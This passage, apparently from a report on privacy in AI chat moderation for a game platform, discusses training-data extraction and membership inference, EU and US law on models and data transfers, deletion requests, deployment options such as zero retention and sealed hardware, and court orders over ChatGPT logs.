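This was close to a worst case, because the researchers had trained the models to output personal details. But repetition is common in chat, and a player who posts the same invitation in every match could easily produce 20 copies.

Szep and colleagues found that, for names in German hospital letters, how often a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. They suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more.

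### How much membership inference reveals

Membership inference has improved quickly. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports a method that detected 14% of training examples while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other texts. An earlier method had detected 1.8%. Results depend heavily on the data, though. One attack in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) detected 41% of the examples in some datasets but about 1% in another, which is no better than chance at a false positive rate of 1%.

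Attackers can identify training examples much more reliably if they have the model as it was before fine-tuning. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) measured how often its attack ranked a training example above another text, where guessing would give 50%. On two language models, the attack succeeded 90% and 94% of the time with the original model for comparison, and 61% and 64% without it. A platform that fine-tunes an open-weight model gives attackers this advantage, since they can download the same starting model.

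These attacks need the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which a label-only filter doesn't reveal. Even with those probabilities, an attacker who tests messages at random learns little. The invented platform carries 3.65 billion messages a year and trains on 2 million, about one in 1,800. At the rates Ilić and colleagues report, testing a million messages would correctly flag about 77 as training data and wrongly flag about 1,000. If other evidence already gives a message a 50% chance of being in the training data, a flag raises this to 99%.

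Learning that the message "gg" was in a training set harms nobody. But if the platform trained a model only on conversations with confirmed victims of grooming, learning that a conversation was in the training set would reveal that one of the participants was a victim.

### When European law counts a model as anonymous

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their personal data from the model or that its answers could reveal such data, even by accident. As with a dataset, the test covers all means reasonably likely to be used. A model can't pass if it is designed to provide personal data about people in its training set, for example by imitating a particular person's voice.

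The EDPB expects the company to support its claim with evidence, including how it chose and cleaned the data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted extraction and membership inference attacks. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. A filter that only employees can use may need less testing than one anybody can download. If the company's documents don't support its claim, the authority may find that the company has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

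If a company trained the model unlawfully, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data and on who uses it:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the same company uses it | The authority decides case by case, and the unlawful training counts against a claim of legitimate interests |
| The model contains personal data and another company uses it | The second company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a violation |
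| The model is anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model itself, though it still covers any new messages the model processes |

Authorities can fine the company that did the training or order it to delete part of the dataset. If deleting part of it isn't possible, they can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. Under the last row of the table, a company could keep the benefit of unlawful training by making the model anonymous afterwards, but authorities can still act against the training itself.

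### The argument that models contain no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection reached a very different conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), which argues that large language models store no personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely one fragment is to follow another. According to the Commissioner, neither the fragments nor these relationships are information about a particular Mia Müller. The Danish data protection authority had earlier compared a model to a statistical report.

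On this view, a person can ask a company to correct or delete what a chatbot writes but has no such rights over the model. Also, if one company trains a model unlawfully, that doesn't make it unlawful for another company to use it.

The Commissioner accepts that attacks have extracted training text but considers them disproportionately difficult and possibly illegal. One research team reported a cost of about $200. The Commissioner objects that that figure omits the expertise required and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. An attacker needs that comparison to tell a memorised phone number from an invented one.

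The argument that a model contains no personal data because it stores only fragments is weak, since a computer stores every document as numbers that mean nothing on their own. The EDPB similarly observes that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, that a model contains personal data only if someone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that retrieves it.

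The argument about effort is stronger, but it depends on the model. Noor and colleagues used only the preceding text to recover 95% of the phone numbers that appeared 20 times in one model's training data, and anyone can check a phone number by calling it. The fact that an attack may be illegal isn't decisive either. In its 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. For a filter that returns only a label, the Commissioner's conclusion is often right for the simpler reason that hardly anything can get out.

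### Removing duplicates and adding noise

The easiest precaution is to remove repeated text before training. According to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier research found that this can substantially reduce extraction of training data. On a chat platform, the software should look for repeated gamertags and phone numbers as well as identical messages, because players put the same number in different sentences. The software can keep a count of common insults so that the filter still learns how frequent they are.

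Differential privacy, which adds noise to published counts, can also protect training. To protect each player, the invented platform would train as follows:

1. Choose players at random, say about 1,000 of the 100,000.
2. For each player, calculate the adjustment to the parameters that would make the model fit that player's messages better.
3. If the adjustment is larger than a fixed limit, *C*, shrink it to *C*. This is called clipping.
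4. Add the adjustments together, then add random noise to every parameter in proportion to *C*.
5. Divide the result by 1,000 and change the parameters by that amount.
6. Repeat, keeping a running total of ε, and stop when it reaches the maximum set in advance.

If *C* is 1, the software divides an adjustment of size 8 by eight and leaves an adjustment of size 0.5 unchanged, so no one can influence the model much, however many messages they wrote. The noise hides the influence that remains.

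Clipping without noise isn't reliable. In Noor and colleagues' tests it delayed extraction in Llama, but after 50 repetitions the model still produced every address and number. With noise and an ε of 5, none of the four models produced any, in 9,600 attempts. The cost was lower accuracy, as their results for sorting news articles into four topics show:

| Model | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with clipping and noise |
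|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 90% | 75% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 89% | 48% |

Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, which may exaggerate how much private training reduces performance, because Szep and colleagues found that it often needs larger batches and higher learning rates. In their test on financial documents, accuracy still fell from 87% to 75% at an ε of 6.

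The guarantee in Noor and colleagues' experiment is also narrower than a player might expect, because they clipped each training example separately, so an ε of 5 protects only one message. For a player with 20 messages, the formal guarantee weakens to an ε of at least 100, which is too weak to be useful in practice. Clipping by player avoids this but usually reduces accuracy more. As with published counts, accuracy is likely to fall most for rare offences such as grooming.

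### Retraining and unlearning

The surest way to remove a player's messages from a model is to retrain it without them, starting from a version that was never trained on them. Retraining a large chatbot this way could cost millions of dollars, but retraining a small filter may take only hours, and the platform has to retrain the filter regularly anyway.

Unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it fully. Szep and colleagues tested a method called UnDial, which lowers the probability of chosen words while training the model to otherwise imitate its earlier behaviour. After they applied it to 40% of the names in the financial documents, the number of tested names the model completed fell from 3,601 to 2,717, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 76%.

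The experiment tested different names from those the model had been trained to unlearn. It therefore shows that UnDial made the model less likely to produce names in general, but reveals little about whether UnDial can erase one person from a model. A platform would also have to use a player's messages again to make the model unlearn them.

Suppressed text may still be in a model's parameters. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered pieces of New York Times articles from its earlier training. Someone with the parameters of an "unlearned" model could try the same. Unlearning is therefore most useful as a temporary measure until the next full retraining.

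### Orders to delete models

American regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the model itself. In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and about keeping their photos after they deactivated their accounts.

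The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of its Ever app, and 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement, but it could keep material the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. It neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations.

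Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces this remedy to the FTC's earlier case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. But the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, notes that settlements with Google and Facebook had let those companies keep their models. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement* describes later settlements that required deletion, including one with Ring, Amazon's camera company, and one with an education technology company.

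Because of the words "in whole or in part", a similar order would cover the invented platform's whole model even if it had added only 10,000 unlawfully collected messages to 2 million lawful ones. European authorities are supposed to consider milder measures first, such as retraining. The platform can limit its losses by recording which messages went into each model and leaving out any whose origin is doubtful.

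### A deletion request after training

Suppose the platform trained its current filter in March on a sample that included 40 messages from Jasmine, a player in the EU. In June, she asks the platform to delete her data. Under the GDPR, the platform normally has one month to respond, or three in complex cases. The right to deletion has exceptions, such as data needed in a legal claim.

The platform has to look well beyond her account:

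| What to find | What to do |
|---|---|
| Her messages in the live log | Delete them, except evidence it still needs for an appeal or legal claim |
| Other players' messages that mention her | Remove her name and gamertag where she has a right to this, and keep the rest |
| Her 40 messages in the training sample and any test set | Use the key to find her code, then delete them |
| Labels, annotators' notes and risk scores | Delete them along with the messages |
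| Copies held by a vendor or university | Tell the recipients to delete them, unless this is impossible or disproportionately difficult |
| Backups | Let them expire on schedule, and delete her data again if anyone restores one |
| Models trained on her messages | Test them, then keep, retrain or withdraw them |

If the platform has destroyed the key, it may be unable to find her messages in the sample. She could help by supplying her gamertag or a sentence she remembers writing. The platform also needs a short list of deleted account IDs for the backups. This list is itself personal data and should contain only the IDs.

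Before it deletes the 40 messages, the platform should use them to test whether the model reproduces anything she wrote. If the filter returns only labels, few people have access to it and the tests turn up none of her text, the platform has a good argument that the model is anonymous and that her request doesn't cover it. The platform should still leave her messages out of the next version. If the model is a chatbot that completes her phone number, the platform should withdraw it or block the number immediately, then retrain the model.

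Retraining for each deletion request would be wasteful. If 1% of the 100,000 people in the sample asked for deletion each year, the platform would have to retrain almost three times a day. Retraining monthly would handle about 83 requests at a time and usually meet the one-month deadline. The EDPB also suggests waiting a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object or ask for deletion while a message is still easy to remove.

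In its reply to Jasmine, the platform should say what it has deleted and what remains. It could tell her that her messages are gone from the log and the training sample, that backups will expire within 30 days, and that the March filter will run until a new one replaces it on 1 July.

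## Choosing where the model runs

Deleting a player's messages is much easier if no vendor holds copies, and the platform can avoid creating such copies by choosing where its model runs. It can send every message over the internet to another company's model, keep every message inside its organisational boundary (the line between the systems and staff it controls and those of other organisations), or use one of several arrangements in between.

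The options for where the model runs differ in who could read a message, what stays in storage and how much privacy depends on a contract. A contract can forbid a vendor's engineers from opening messages, but it doesn't remove their ability to do so. A platform doesn't have to rely on that promise if it never sends the vendor a readable message.

### Seven arrangements

| Where the model runs | Who could read a message | What stays in storage | What rests on contract |
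|---|---|---|---|
| Outside model service | Platform and vendor | Often a vendor's copy, for about a month | No training, limited staff access, deletion on time |
| Outside service with zero retention | Platform, and the vendor during processing | No vendor's copy, with exceptions | That the vendor keeps nothing |
| Outside service with regional hosting | Platform and vendor | The same as without it, but in a chosen region | The location, and everything in the first row |
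| Private cloud | Platform, and in principle the cloud company | Whatever the platform saves | That the cloud company doesn't look |
| Open-weight model on the platform's machines | Platform | Whatever the platform saves | Only the platform's promises to its users |
| The user's device | The people in the conversation, and the platform if the app reports a message | Nothing central, except reports | That the app reports only what the platform has disclosed |
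| Sealed hardware | In principle, nobody at the operator | Nothing after the answer | Little, though users must trust the chip maker and the software |

In a private cloud, the platform rents machines from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft and runs the model in its own account. The platform can encrypt its stored log with keys that the cloud company doesn't have. But an ordinary model can only process readable text, so the platform has to decrypt each message on a machine that the cloud company controls.

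The table covers only the model. The platform still has its own log in every row except possibly the last two, and its moderators can read what the model flags.

### What zero retention covers

With zero retention, a vendor processes a message and keeps no copy. OpenAI offers this for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. According to OpenAI's *your data*, the company doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs that it checks for abuse. Customers can apply to have their content left out of these logs. If the invented platform sent all its chat through the API under the default setting, OpenAI would hold up to 300 million of its messages at any time.

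The rules also depend on which part of the API the platform uses:

| Use of OpenAI's API | What OpenAI keeps by default | Is zero retention available? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring messages with its ready-made moderation classifier | Nothing | Yes, though it changes little |
| Asking a language model about a message | Up to 30 days of abuse logs, and stored responses in some cases | Yes, with approval |
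| Fine-tuning a model on the platform's chat | The training files, until the platform deletes them | No |

A platform could therefore score 10 million messages a day without leaving any copies at OpenAI, but uploading its sample of 2 million messages to train a better filter would leave a copy of the whole sample there.

Zero retention has exceptions even for approved customers. OpenAI keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. It may hold encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it. Most business customers would rarely trigger those classifiers, but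 a moderation system could do so more often because it is designed to send threats and grooming messages to the model.

A customer can't easily check that a vendor has kept nothing. Independent audits help, but they cover the vendor's systems at particular times, not what happened to each message. Zero retention also doesn't settle the question from Ambriz of whether a vendor is able to use the conversations for itself. A vendor that keeps no copy has a stronger position than one that keeps copies and promises not to use them, but someone could still argue that it was able to use each message while processing it.

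### Storage in a region and inference in a region

Data residency is a requirement or promise that data be stored or processed in a particular country or region. Storing a message and running a model on it are separate operations, and vendors often promise only the storage. OpenAI offers ten regions for its API:

| Region | Storage in the region | Inference in the region |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Europe | Yes | Yes, for supported models and functions |
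| United Arab Emirates | Yes | For a few models |
| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | No |

If a British platform chose the UK as its data region, OpenAI would keep the platform's stored content there but might process the messages, and temporarily store them, elsewhere. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, business versions of ChatGPT offer storage in ten places but in-region inference only in the United States or Europe.

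Even where OpenAI promises both, the promise covers only the customer's content, not what the company calls system data, such as account details, usage statistics and billing records. Customers who choose a region outside the United States also need approval for one of OpenAI's retention controls, and residency adds 10% to the price of eligible models released since March 2026. By contrast, OpenAI tells ordinary ChatGPT users that it stores their content on its own and its service providers' systems "in the US and around the world".

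### How large a machine the platform needs

A mid-sized platform can probably afford to run its own classifier. Suppose the model reads 50 tokens for each message. A line of game chat averages about three words, or perhaps five tokens, so this leaves room for several earlier lines and labels for the speakers. The daily total is

10,000,000 × 50 = 500 million tokens,

or about 5,800 a second on average. Traffic isn't even, so the platform should plan for an evening peak of perhaps three times that, or 17,400.

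Running a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations per token. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can in theory perform almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The table assumes it achieves 400 trillion in practice and that the model returns only a label.

| Size of model | Operations a second at the peak | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 66 million parameters, such as DistilBERT | 2.3 trillion | 1, almost idle |
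| 8 billion | 280 trillion | 1 |
| 70 billion | 2,400 trillion | 7 |

A real system needs at least one spare chip, and the estimate depends heavily on the length of the input. If the platform puts 1,000 tokens of rules before every message, the 8-billion-parameter model has 21 times as much text to process and needs about 15 chips. Software can avoid most of this extra work by processing the rules once and reusing the result.

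The platform can also score every message with a small model and pass only the 189,000 it flags each day to a large one. Three chips could run the 70-billion-parameter model for this, even at 1,050 tokens per message. This arrangement suits an in-house system much better than an outside service. An outside service would receive only 2% of the chat, but that would include most of the threats, sexual messages and confessions.

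Engineers will probably cost more than the chips. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, two chips would cost $144 a day, less than one engineer. The platform needs several engineers to update the model, measure its errors and repair it at any hour, while a vendor spreads those costs over many customers.

### Scoring messages on the user's device

A small model can run on a player's phone or computer and score a message before the app sends it or after it arrives. Apple's Communication Safety, for example, checks images for nudity on a child's iPhone without sending them to Apple. Running the model on the device also works with end-to-end encryption, since the device has the readable message.

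A filter on the sender's device is easy to evade, because someone who wants to harass others can use a modified app. A filter on the recipient's device protects the recipient better, because recipients have no such reason to disable it. But if the app only hides the message, the platform never learns who sent it and can't stop the sender from insulting someone else.

An on-device filter protects privacy best when the recipient decides whether to report a flagged message. If the app reported flagged messages automatically, more than half of the reports would be about harmless messages at the error rates assumed earlier. In an encrypted chat, automatic reports would also break the promise that only the participants can read the messages.

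### Sealed hardware

Some servers have processors that can run a model without letting the server's operator see the data. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. In a typical design:

1. The processor encrypts the memory that the model uses, with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in that memory and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in.
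3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the message so that only this software can decode it.
5. The software runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and erases the message.

Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. It uses Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. Meta's Private Processing (2025) lets its AI summarise unread WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them, and sends requests through another company's relay to hide the user's IP address. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own AI chips.

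These systems return the answer to the user, but a moderation system has to send some results to the platform. The invented platform could run its filter on rented machines of this kind and program it to release only flagged messages. Its staff then couldn't open the other 9.8 million messages a day, as long as the platform kept no separate readable log. If the platform ran the model in-house on ordinary servers, an administrator could open any message.

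The players would still have to trust the software, because the platform writes it and could release a version that reveals more data. Outsiders therefore have to inspect each version, and the app has to refuse any they haven't inspected. The hardware is also vulnerable. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns the data centre.

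### European rules on sending data abroad

The GDPR lets companies send personal data outside Europe only under certain conditions. A company may do so if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. Otherwise, it usually needs safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the Commission, and it must check that the destination's laws don't undermine those safeguards. The GDPR also has narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent, but they don't suit a constant stream of chat.

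The Commission has recognised the United States three times. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the first two decisions, in cases brought by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, because of American surveillance laws and the lack of remedies for Europeans. The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023 and covers only American companies that sign up. More than 3,700 had done so by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

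Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent, and that intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The court upheld the Commission's decision on 3 September 2025, as Wery (2025) reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled when Duball wrote in November 2026.

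A newer objection is based on Trump v. Slaughter, in which the US Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the FTC without cause. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC and calls on the Commission to withdraw it. In July, the EDPB asked for a review.

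US and EU officials disagree with noyb. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that the FTC's powers and duties had not changed. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said its assessment was continuing and that the judgment did not affect other transfer tools, such as standard clauses. noyb's point about independence is strong, because the Commission chose to base its decision on that independence. But the framework remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it.

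The invented platform can therefore send European players' messages to a certified American vendor for now. Signing the standard clauses as well would be sensible, in case the framework fails. The clauses are only a partial solution, because they don't bind American intelligence agencies and the objections to surveillance also apply to transfers made under them.

### Why remote access counts as a transfer

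Under EU law, a message stored on a server in Europe can count as transferred abroad if staff outside Europe can open it remotely. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, of which €485 million was for unlawful transfers to China. TikTok had told the regulator that it stored European users' data in the United States and Singapore, not in China, but staff in China could open it remotely. The regulator treated this access as a transfer and found that TikTok had not shown that the data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's.

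Shortly before the decision, TikTok also told the regulator that some European data had been stored on Chinese servers, contrary to its earlier statements. TikTok has appealed against the decision.

The ruling matters to a platform that hosts its model in Frankfurt. If a contractor in Manila supplies the night moderators, every European message they open is a transfer to the Philippines. According to the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer requires a separate company receiving the data, so it isn't a transfer when the platform's own employee reads a message on a business trip. The platform still has to keep that employee's access secure.

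### American orders for data held abroad

US authorities can force an American company to hand over messages it stores in Europe. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it keeps the data. The authorities still need the appropriate legal order, which for the contents of messages is usually a warrant. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order isn't sufficient reason for a transfer unless an international agreement supports it, so the company may face conflicting duties.

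In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without France's agreement. He said under oath that he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened and that Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded.

European hosting by American companies still has some value, though his answer is often taken to show otherwise. Regional storage can satisfy a customer's contract or a local rule, and keeping staff in the region reduces everyday access from abroad. But neither changes which courts the company has to obey. An American game company that replaces Microsoft with its own server in Frankfurt gains no protection from those courts, since they can order it directly to hand over the data.

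Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also limited the access that people and companies linked to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries may have to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The rule applies to linked identifiers, such as an email address together with a device ID, above 100,000 people, and to health data above 10,000. It generally prohibits selling such data to those people and companies, and requires prescribed security measures for hiring a vendor or employee in those countries.

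Unlike most privacy laws, this rule applies even if the company has encrypted or de-identified the data. If the platform wanted annotators in China to label its chat logs, replacing names with codes would not exempt the data. Removing the device IDs and email addresses would at least keep those identifiers from counting towards the threshold.

### The case for in-house processing

Running an open-weight model on its own machines gives the platform control it couldn't get from a contract, because a vendor that never receives a message can't keep it, train on it, lose it in a breach or pass it to a buyer in a bankruptcy, as Character.AI proposed to do with its users' chats. The platform can't test a vendor's promise to delete messages, but it can block its own model's server from connecting to the internet and test that the block works.

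Sharing the logs with fewer recipients also leaves attackers fewer places to steal them from. In October 2025 Discord announced that attackers had obtained data, including about 70,000 users' identity documents, through a company that handled its customer support. That company did not run an AI model, but the risk is similar whenever a platform gives sensitive data to another company.

Running the model in-house also has legal advantages. Without a vendor, a Californian player can't claim that an outside AI company listened in, so there is no dispute over what the vendor was able to do. The platform still needs consent or an exception for its own scanning. In Europe, an in-house model run by European staff on European machines avoids the rules on data transfers. A European company with no American presence also largely avoids the CLOUD Act.

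In-house processing can improve moderation too. A platform that sends its chat to a vendor has good reason to remove phone numbers and ages first, but those details may be signs of grooming, and an in-house model can read the original messages. The platform also decides when to change the model, so a vendor's new release can't make its measured error rates out of date.

These benefits are largest for private and intimate conversations, and for platforms that can secure their own systems. A five-person studio might protect its players better by sending messages to a large vendor with zero retention than by keeping them on a server it has no time to patch.

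The studio's own model might also be less accurate than a vendor's. If the vendor's model wrongly flagged 1% of the invented platform's harmless messages and the studio's flagged 2%, false alarms would rise from 99,000 to 198,000 a day, and the platform's own moderators would have up to 99,000 more harmless messages to review each day.

### What in-house processing leaves unsolved

Despite these benefits, in-house processing does not fully settle the privacy concern, because a player may object just as much to a moderator in the next town reading a private message as to an engineer at a vendor reading it. In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, the recipient is only one of the factors that make a flow of information appropriate. In-house processing reduces the number of recipients, but does not change the purpose or the conditions under which the player wrote the message.

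Employees can misuse data without sending it anywhere. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the camera company Ring had given all its employees and hundreds of contractors access to customers' videos, and that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in private spaces such as bathrooms and bedrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. A platform can reduce this risk by showing moderators only flagged messages and logging each time someone opens one, but it needs these controls whether or not the model runs in house.

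Keeping the data in house can even make new uses easier. A platform that wants a vendor to predict which players will spend the most has to negotiate a contract, and a lawyer may question the project. If the log is already on an internal server, an analyst can start the same project in an afternoon. The legal limits on secondary use apply equally to both, but the in-house project is harder for anyone outside the company to notice.

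A breach of the platform's own systems exposes the log wherever the model runs. An in-house model can also flag players wrongly, and a player it gets suspended for harmless banter needs the same appeal as one flagged by a vendor's model.

The ePrivacy Directive's consent requirement for private messages applies to in-house scanning too.

### The order to produce ChatGPT logs

Courts can order a company to keep and disclose chat logs it has never shared with a vendor. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to examine how ChatGPT uses their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely. The order included deleted and temporary chats, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. OpenAI normally erased such chats within 30 days. District Judge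 Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in June, and the general duty to keep new chats ended in September.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and that the order did not affect API or business customers. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers instead of handing over the whole sample. Wang rejected this offer, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

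Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before OpenAI had a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

Wang considered users' privacy adequately protected by existing court orders and by what she called OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" of the 20 million logs, as Law360 reported. Since a protective order limits what the recipients may do with the logs, the risk is much smaller than if OpenAI had published them. But removing names does little to protect someone whose story is distinctive, and the users were not involved in the lawsuit.

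OpenAI ran its own model on its own users' chats, but the court could still demand the logs because OpenAI had them. For a platform that expects lawsuits, a short deletion period is more useful than a private server. But it has to be in place before a dispute begins, because destroying relevant evidence afterwards can be unlawful. If a court ordered the invented platform to keep all its chat for four months, the platform would accumulate 1.2 billion messages that it would otherwise have started to delete.

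Criminal investigators ask for chats too. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected*. That was over four times as many as a year earlier, though still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI also reports some users itself. In Florida, it told the FBI about a man who had repeatedly described plans to harm his former girlfriend, and he pleaded guilty to stalking and making electronic threats. Few people would object to that report, but OpenAI could make it only because software scanned the conversation and the company could read it.

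### The suit over contractors reading chats

A company can run its own model and still let other companies' workers read the conversations. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported on 14 September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's answers. It draws on leaked internal documents and prompts. The reviewers look for faults such as flattery, condescension and excessive use of emojis. They work separately from the teams that look for threats and self-harm, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

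Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI first uses its Privacy Filter to remove personal details, though it acknowledged that some sensitive details still get through. Reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live (Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). This summary is particularly risky because it combines clues that would otherwise be scattered over many conversations.

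Later that month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has decided whether OpenAI misled anyone or whether users consented.

OpenAI is partly open about the practice. Its help page on consumer data states that authorised staff and service providers may read content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters, and improve its models unless the user has opted out (OpenAI). The company could argue that this amounts to disclosure, but a court applying the test in Calhoun would ask whether a reasonable user would have understood from OpenAI's disclosures that contractors might read whole conversations.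 Cox quotes a person who works with the prompts and doubts that users imagine this.

Constantin notes that in Europe, the SRB ruling means OpenAI can't avoid its duty to inform users by pointing out that reviewers don't know their names. The ruling gives little guidance on whether a help page is enough to meet that duty.

The dispute would be much the same if every reviewer were an OpenAI employee. Users might find "employee" less alarming than "contractor", but a stranger would still be reading about their illnesses and marriages. For the invented platform, an in-house model therefore achieves little if an outside firm supplies the annotators. The organisational boundary has to include the people who label and review messages, and players should know they exist.

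### The objection to being read at all

Some people object even if no person sees the message. In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner, defending automated surveillance by intelligence agencies, argued that sifting data by computer can't in itself invade privacy, because a computer isn't sentient. By that reasoning, an in-house classifier doesn't invade the sender's privacy if it scores a message as harmless and immediately discards it. The argument has some force, since nobody has learned anything about the sender.

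But the sender can't know in advance which messages the software will flag. A teenager who wants to tell a friend that she is gay, or that she cuts herself, has to consider that a moderator may read the message, and she may decide not to write it. This harm can occur even if the software never flags anything she writes, because it comes from the possibility of being read. Running the model in house reduces the number of possible readers, but the number may not matter to her.

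This objection is weak in a public lobby, where players already write for strangers, and much stronger in a private channel between friends. The platform could address it in private channels by relying on complaints instead of scanning, but it would then miss abuse that nobody reports. Filters on recipients' devices would catch some of this abuse without giving the platform the messages.
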